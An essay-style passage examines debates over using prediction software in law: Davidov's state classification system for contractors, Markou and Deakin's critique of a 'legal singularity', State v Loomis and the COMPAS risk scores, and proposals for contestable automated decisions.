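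In a second study, *Decisional Shortcuts and Selection Effects*, Alexander and Feizollahi examined ten years of US district court decisions and found that the claimant's occupation strongly predicted the result. They suggest that judges may use occupation as a shortcut because the law defines "employee" so badly. Lawyers may then take on clients from occupations that tend to win, which brings more cases of the same kind to court.

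This finding weakens both sides' arguments. Judges who rely on a claimant's occupation are not weighing all the details of the case together, as Mummery described, and a program trained on their decisions would learn the same shortcut. The program's one advantage is that an engineer can test it for the shortcut, which nobody can do with a judge. The engineer would change only the claimant's occupation, as Alarie changed one fact in the stamp-printing case, and see whether the answer changes.

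### A first answer from the state

Davidov proposes using prediction to check the label an employer gives a worker. A business that wanted to engage someone as an independent contractor would first have to apply to a state-run automated system. The business would report the facts, and the system would estimate from past cases how likely a court would be to find that the person was an employee. If the system refused permission, the business could not lawfully treat the person as a contractor unless a court ruled otherwise.

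The system would send the reported facts and its conclusion to the worker, who could ask at any time for a new assessment based on their own account. Either side could go to court, and only a court could settle the worker's status. Davidov accepts that the scheme would have drawbacks. Businesses would sometimes have to challenge a wrong refusal, and in close cases they might avoid genuine contractors and hire larger firms instead. He wants to automate the assessments because there are too many contracts for officials to check.

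Most of Markou and Deakin's argument does not apply to Davidov's proposal, because they object to replacing adjudication and Davidov leaves it with the courts. The program would replace a label written by the party that profits from it, and that label is not legal reasoning. The political choice would also be fairly visible, since a legislature would have to debate and pass the new default. Davidov thanks Deakin, among others, for comments.

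The objection still applies when the program is wrong about the law. Workers can correct the facts, but if the program misclassifies a new kind of work, the correct facts will produce the same wrong answer. Davidov acknowledges this risk, and also worries that too few cases would reach the courts to keep the law developing, that judges might defer to the program, and that nobody would understand how it reached its results. He thinks careful design can reduce all four risks. Still, if such a system had existed when Uber came to London and had been trained mostly on old minicab cases, it might well have approved Uber's contracts. The drivers would then have had to challenge an official finding as well as the company.

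The right to go to court would also favour employers. A company that disagrees with a refusal can usually pay a lawyer, while a driver who disagrees with an approval faces the barriers that Davidov describes. Courts would therefore hear more of the cases employers wanted to bring, and the system would later be trained on those judgments. Test cases brought for workers by a labour inspectorate or a union would help. The system could also refuse to approve any arrangement unlike its past cases, so that a company with a new business model, rather than its drivers, would have to go to court.

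## What changes when prediction replaces a judge's decision

Davidov would have a program predict a worker's status but leave the binding decision to a court. Markou and Deakin worry about letting the prediction replace that decision. They write in the chapter's abstract that several jurisdictions were already trialling machine learning for core functions of the legal system, including adjudication. They expect this to do harm whether or not the legal singularity ever arrives.

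### Harm from a goal nobody reaches

Markou and Deakin argue that if a complete legal system is a mirage, money spent on reaching it goes to "ultimately fruitless uses". This is the weakest of their predictions. Their abstract gives no figure for the waste, and a project can miss its goal and still cover its costs. Blue J has found customers for its tax predictions although tax law is far from complete. The worry is more serious when the money is public, because a court service that buys a prediction system cannot spend the same money on judges, interpreters or legal aid.

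Markou and Deakin also expect the legal system to lose some of its autonomy, meaning its ability to decide for itself what matters legally. Suppose a software company scores tenants from 0 to 100 for the risk of not paying rent, and a housing court treats everyone above 70 as a likely defaulter. Tenants on either side of 70 then get different treatment, although no legislator or judge chose that number. Markou and Deakin call maintaining the boundary between law and technology an urgent task, and add that nothing in how societies are organised guarantees that the rule of law will survive.

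In the book's introduction, Deakin and Markou describe the result as the rule of law giving way to a "rule of technology". The idea comes from the French jurist Alain Supiot, who sees law as a technique for making technology humane. Factory legislation, for example, limited how long people had to keep up with steam engines that could run all night. The fear is that if courts themselves ran on the technology, nobody would stand outside it to set the limits. That fear is overstated for a court that uses one program for one purpose, but a judge who relies on a score every day is badly placed to rule on whether the score is lawful.

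### Simulating a judgment and giving one

Markou and Deakin rely on Mireille Hildebrandt for the distinction between predicting and judging. In *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2017), she grants that systems that learn from data may be far more successful at predicting the content of the law.

Hildebrandt (2020) objects in *Code-Driven Law* that a judgment involves more than its content. She explains that legal norms contain words such as "reasonableness" that people can read in more than one way. Whoever applies the norm has to choose a reading and give reasons for it, and the other side can argue for a different one. Someone must eventually end the argument, and under the rule of law that is an independent court, not the legislature or the officials who enforce the rule.

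Suppose a program gives a tenant a 92 percent chance of losing her case. She can dispute the forecast by showing that courts usually decide such cases differently. If a judge rules against her, she can also argue on appeal that courts ought to decide such cases differently. People occasionally win that way, as May Donoghue did.

How far a decision can be contested depends more on the institutions around it than on who or what made it. When a supreme court rules, the loser usually cannot appeal, even though every judge is human. Hildebrandt's distinction is a good reason never to treat a forecast as a final decision, but it does not rule out a machine that hears arguments and gives reasons, so long as a higher court can overturn its rulings.

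According to a Jotwell review of her 2017 article, she also has a practical worry that lawyers who leave their work to machines may lose the skill to check it, and that a right to contest a ruling is of little use if nobody can spot its errors. She still thinks machine learning may contribute to better legal reasoning "if done well".

### Volokh's test

Eugene Volokh argues that people should use a program that writes sound judicial opinions, just as they should use one that diagnoses illness reliably enough, whether or not they want to call it intelligent. Lucy (2023) reports that a number of jurists now say that judges need not be human.

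No test can confirm a legal ruling as a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, but this weakens Volokh's comparison less than it might seem. He asks only that readers find the opinions sound, which is also how lawyers assess human judges. The objection that a program's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer also adds little, because people have said the same of judges. Deakin and Markou themselves recount the American legal realists' view that judges wrote opinions to "rationalise" their decisions and conceal the real justifications.

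Markou and Deakin's own answer to Volokh is that a judgment puts the force of the state behind one party, which they argue is legitimate only if the process meets people's expectations of a fair procedure. They add, following H.L.A. Hart, that people must be able to scrutinise even valid law on moral grounds, which is difficult when nobody can inspect an algorithm or a company keeps it as a trade secret. This argument works well against a secret scoring formula but is less convincing against a language model that writes full opinions, because critics can scrutinise those as they would a judge's.

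A better objection is that Volokh's test grades opinions one at a time. Suppose 500 judges interpret an unclear clause in several different ways. Their rulings conflict, parties appeal, and a higher court chooses. If a single program replaced all 500, it could write 500 opinions that each seem sound but all contain the same mistake, and there would be no conflicting rulings to expose it. In Markou and Deakin's evolutionary terms, selection needs variation. Volokh could answer by requiring several different programs, but that would bring back the disagreement that Aidid and Alarie want to remove.

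### Who pays for uncertainty?

Aidid and Alarie think their critics defend uncertainty that harms other people. According to Markou, they accuse the critics of valuing complexity for its own sake and of treating lawyers and judges as an elite who decipher the law while everyone else has a minor role. The legal scholar Robert Weber argued in 2020 that the singularity would destroy the predictability on which the rule of law depends. Aidid and Alarie reply that this predictability never existed, since citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to find out what the law is.

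If an employer owes a cleaner £900, but a lawyer would cost more than that and a hearing is a year away, her right to contest the interpretation of her contract is close to worthless. A free and credible forecast that she would win might persuade the employer to pay. She would give up very little by relying on it, because she would not have reached a court anyway.

Markou accepts that such harms are real but replies that the new system would be worse, because the public has little access to the purchasing decisions, supplier contracts and data partnerships that would shape it. He says this is true "on any honest accounting", but he doesn't compare the two systems' harms. He also means a different kind of access from Aidid and Alarie. They want the cleaner to be able to find out her legal position, while he is concerned with who gets to shape the rules. A system could easily improve the first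 kind of access while damaging the second.

His point about who fits the system is stronger. When a program decides from records, people with irregular or badly recorded lives do worse than people with well-documented ones. If the cleaner is paid partly in cash and works for three related companies, her case may not resemble any in the data. In a tribunal she can explain this and argue that the usual categories don't suit her. With an automated system she may get a series of refusals, none of them obviously wrong.

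Markou also regards the "structured friction" of slow court procedures as part of what law is, not simply a drawback, because courts need those procedures to maintain and revise rules. That shows that law takes some time, but not how much. A tenant may need a month to prepare an appeal, but she gains nothing from waiting two years for the hearing. Markou accepts that law need not always be slow, but the largest gap in his position is that he offers no way to distinguish between delay that lets people argue and delay that makes them give up.

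### How discretion moves

Markou's 2026 paper restates the danger as "engineered autopoiesis", an order that keeps the vocabulary of law but replaces legal argument with computational control. Aidid and Alarie say they would leave judges in place and give them better information, but Markou replies that this information changes the judge's job.

"Ex Machina Lex" argues that prediction moves discretion elsewhere instead of reducing it as promised. Somebody still has to decide which facts to record, which past cases a model learns from, what score triggers action, and what happens to people who fit no category. Suppose a benefits office investigates every claim with a fraud score above 80 and then lowers the threshold to 70. More claimants are investigated, although no statute has changed. When one of them reaches a tribunal, it will consider whether her claim was fraudulent, but probably not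 why the threshold is 70.

Predictions also affect which disputes arise. A lawyer who sees an 8 percent chance of success will usually turn the client away. This saves money on hopeless claims, but it also removes some of the unlikely ones that change the law. Regulators, too, use the scores to decide where to look. People also have less time to challenge a penalty when a system detects a breach, decides on it and imposes the penalty in one step. Markou notes that online platforms already work this way, and they often route appeals through the system that made the original decision.

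He overstates how far these choices escape legal control, and two cases he cites are evidence against his claim. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Courts can examine the systems behind a decision, though this takes a determined claimant and several years.

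### State v Loomis

Markou's main example from the courts is *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a risk score. In 2013 prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report contained an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. According to Hildebrandt, the company behind COMPAS trained it on data covering 137 potentially relevant features, and the program calculates a score from a small set of data and an interview.

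COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the assessment when he ruled out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the score because the company kept its method secret, that the score described groups of offenders and not him, and that it took his sex into account.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required judges to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must now include a warning to the judge that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies suggest the program gives minority offenders scores that are too high.

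Markou argues that a score influences a judge even when it is not binding. If a judge releases a man rated "high risk" and the man reoffends, the judge will have to explain the decision, while a judge who imprisons him can point to the score. Markou thinks that over time judges will justify sentences less by legal reasons and more by agreement with statistics. Hildebrandt agrees that the judge stays fully responsible but warns of the "aura of objectivity" around computers.

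*Loomis* shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. The trial judge later said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, or the score may have influenced him without his noticing, and one case isn't enough to tell. Researchers would have to compare the sentences judges gave with and without scores in similar cases. Judges also guessed how dangerous defendants were long before COMPAS, and nobody could inspect how they weighed the factors.

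The Loomis case is much better evidence that discretion moves from the judge to the company that made the program. The company chose the factors, their weights, and the point at which "high" risk begins. The court let it keep the weights secret, so judges are warned that they can't see how the program works but may still use it. Markou fairly points out that Loomis could at least bring his challenge in public, and that the Supreme Court had to answer it.

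### Advice and decisions in 2025

Courts have since begun to use language models, mostly to help with preparation. In *Evans v HMRC* (2025), a disclosure dispute in the UK's tax tribunal, Judge Christopher McNall stated in his published decision that he had used an AI tool to summarise documents. He had checked the summaries, and he weighed the arguments and decided the matter himself. The tool's role was advisory and modest, but summarising also involves choosing what to leave out, and a judge can notice an omission only by reading the documents.

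The American Arbitration Association, a private body, went further in November 2025 with an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The program assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before it takes effect. The human formally decides the case, but in practice a reviewer who almost never changes the draft is hard to distinguish from one who simply signs it.

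In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, Chesterman (2022) placed China at the forefront of using AI in the courtroom and warned that this implies an instrumental view of law, in which the parties are treated as means.

### Markou's remedies

Markou accepts computers in the courts and proposes six principles for their use. People should be able to challenge a system's categories and thresholds as well as its results, and the public should have a say in setting them, as it does in legislation. A score should prompt a judge or official to give reasons and never replace those reasons. There should be time for review before a penalty takes effect, and detection, decision and enforcement should stay separate. Finally, people should be able to present evidence in their own words when the standard form does not fit.

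The most concrete proposal is a "right to a second system". If an appeal only runs the same model again, Markou writes, it is "a loop". He wants a different institution to review the decision, using a different system and different rules. How much this would help depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in:

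0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 percent of cases

If the system that predicts the outcome and the system that reviews it learned from the same flawed judgments, they could be wrong in the same 10 percent of cases, and the review would correct nothing. The reviewer therefore needs different evidence or a different method, not just a different supplier. A human judge who hears the claimant may well be the most reliable way to get both.

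Markou admits that such a review would cost more than an internal appeal, but he does not say who would pay. He also writes that his principles "do not propose new institutions", which is hard to reconcile with review by a separate body. A second system would help the cleaner with a £900 claim only if it were nearly free.

### From "mirage" to "no longer law"

"Ex Machina Lex" (2019) rejected the complete legal system as a mirage. In 2026, Markou conceded that the technical limits might be temporary, but he still rejected such a system because "what it promises is no longer law".

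The emphasis has changed, but the moral objection was there from the start. Deakin and Markou closed their 2020 introduction with a question from the scholars Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, "Should we be building these systems at all?" Another contributor to the book, Lyria Bennett Moses, found it hard to imagine making law fully computable without changing its nature. The newer argument is safer, because progress in AI cannot refute it. But it does not support the complaint about waste in its original form, which assumed that the systems could not be built.

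The dispute is about more than the word "law". Even if the new order were called "regulation by prediction", the people living under it would lose something if they could no longer hear reasons, challenge a category or delay a penalty while they appealed. If the designers kept all of these, Markou would have little left to object to. The argument therefore depends on the losses, and the label adds almost nothing, since historians call the decrees of absolute monarchs law even though their subjects could contest few of them.

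Markou would resist this reading, because he says his argument does not rest on any particular value embodied in legal reasoning. It needs only the premise that society benefits from keeping law, science and the economy as separate systems with their own ways of working. That is a weak reason to offer a tenant facing eviction. He gives a better one when he discusses equality. Legal procedure, he says, lets people turn an unfair situation into a legal claim and sometimes change the rule, as the Uber drivers did. Aidid and Alarie could share that value. They and Markou would then be arguing about how much opportunity to object people should give up for a faster decision, which can be investigated one kind of case at a time.

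Paar (2026), starting from the judiciary, similarly finds "insurmountable structural incompatibilities" between AI and judicial decision-making, and concludes that making room for AI judges would require rethinking the judiciary's role in democratic societies, and so law itself. A democracy could decide to do that, but Markou's last worry is that the new order will arrive without anyone deciding on it, because the alternatives have gradually disappeared. COMPAS reached Loomis's judge in roughly this way. Its makers designed it to help prison and probation officials plan treatment and supervision, and it later appeared in reports to sentencing judges.
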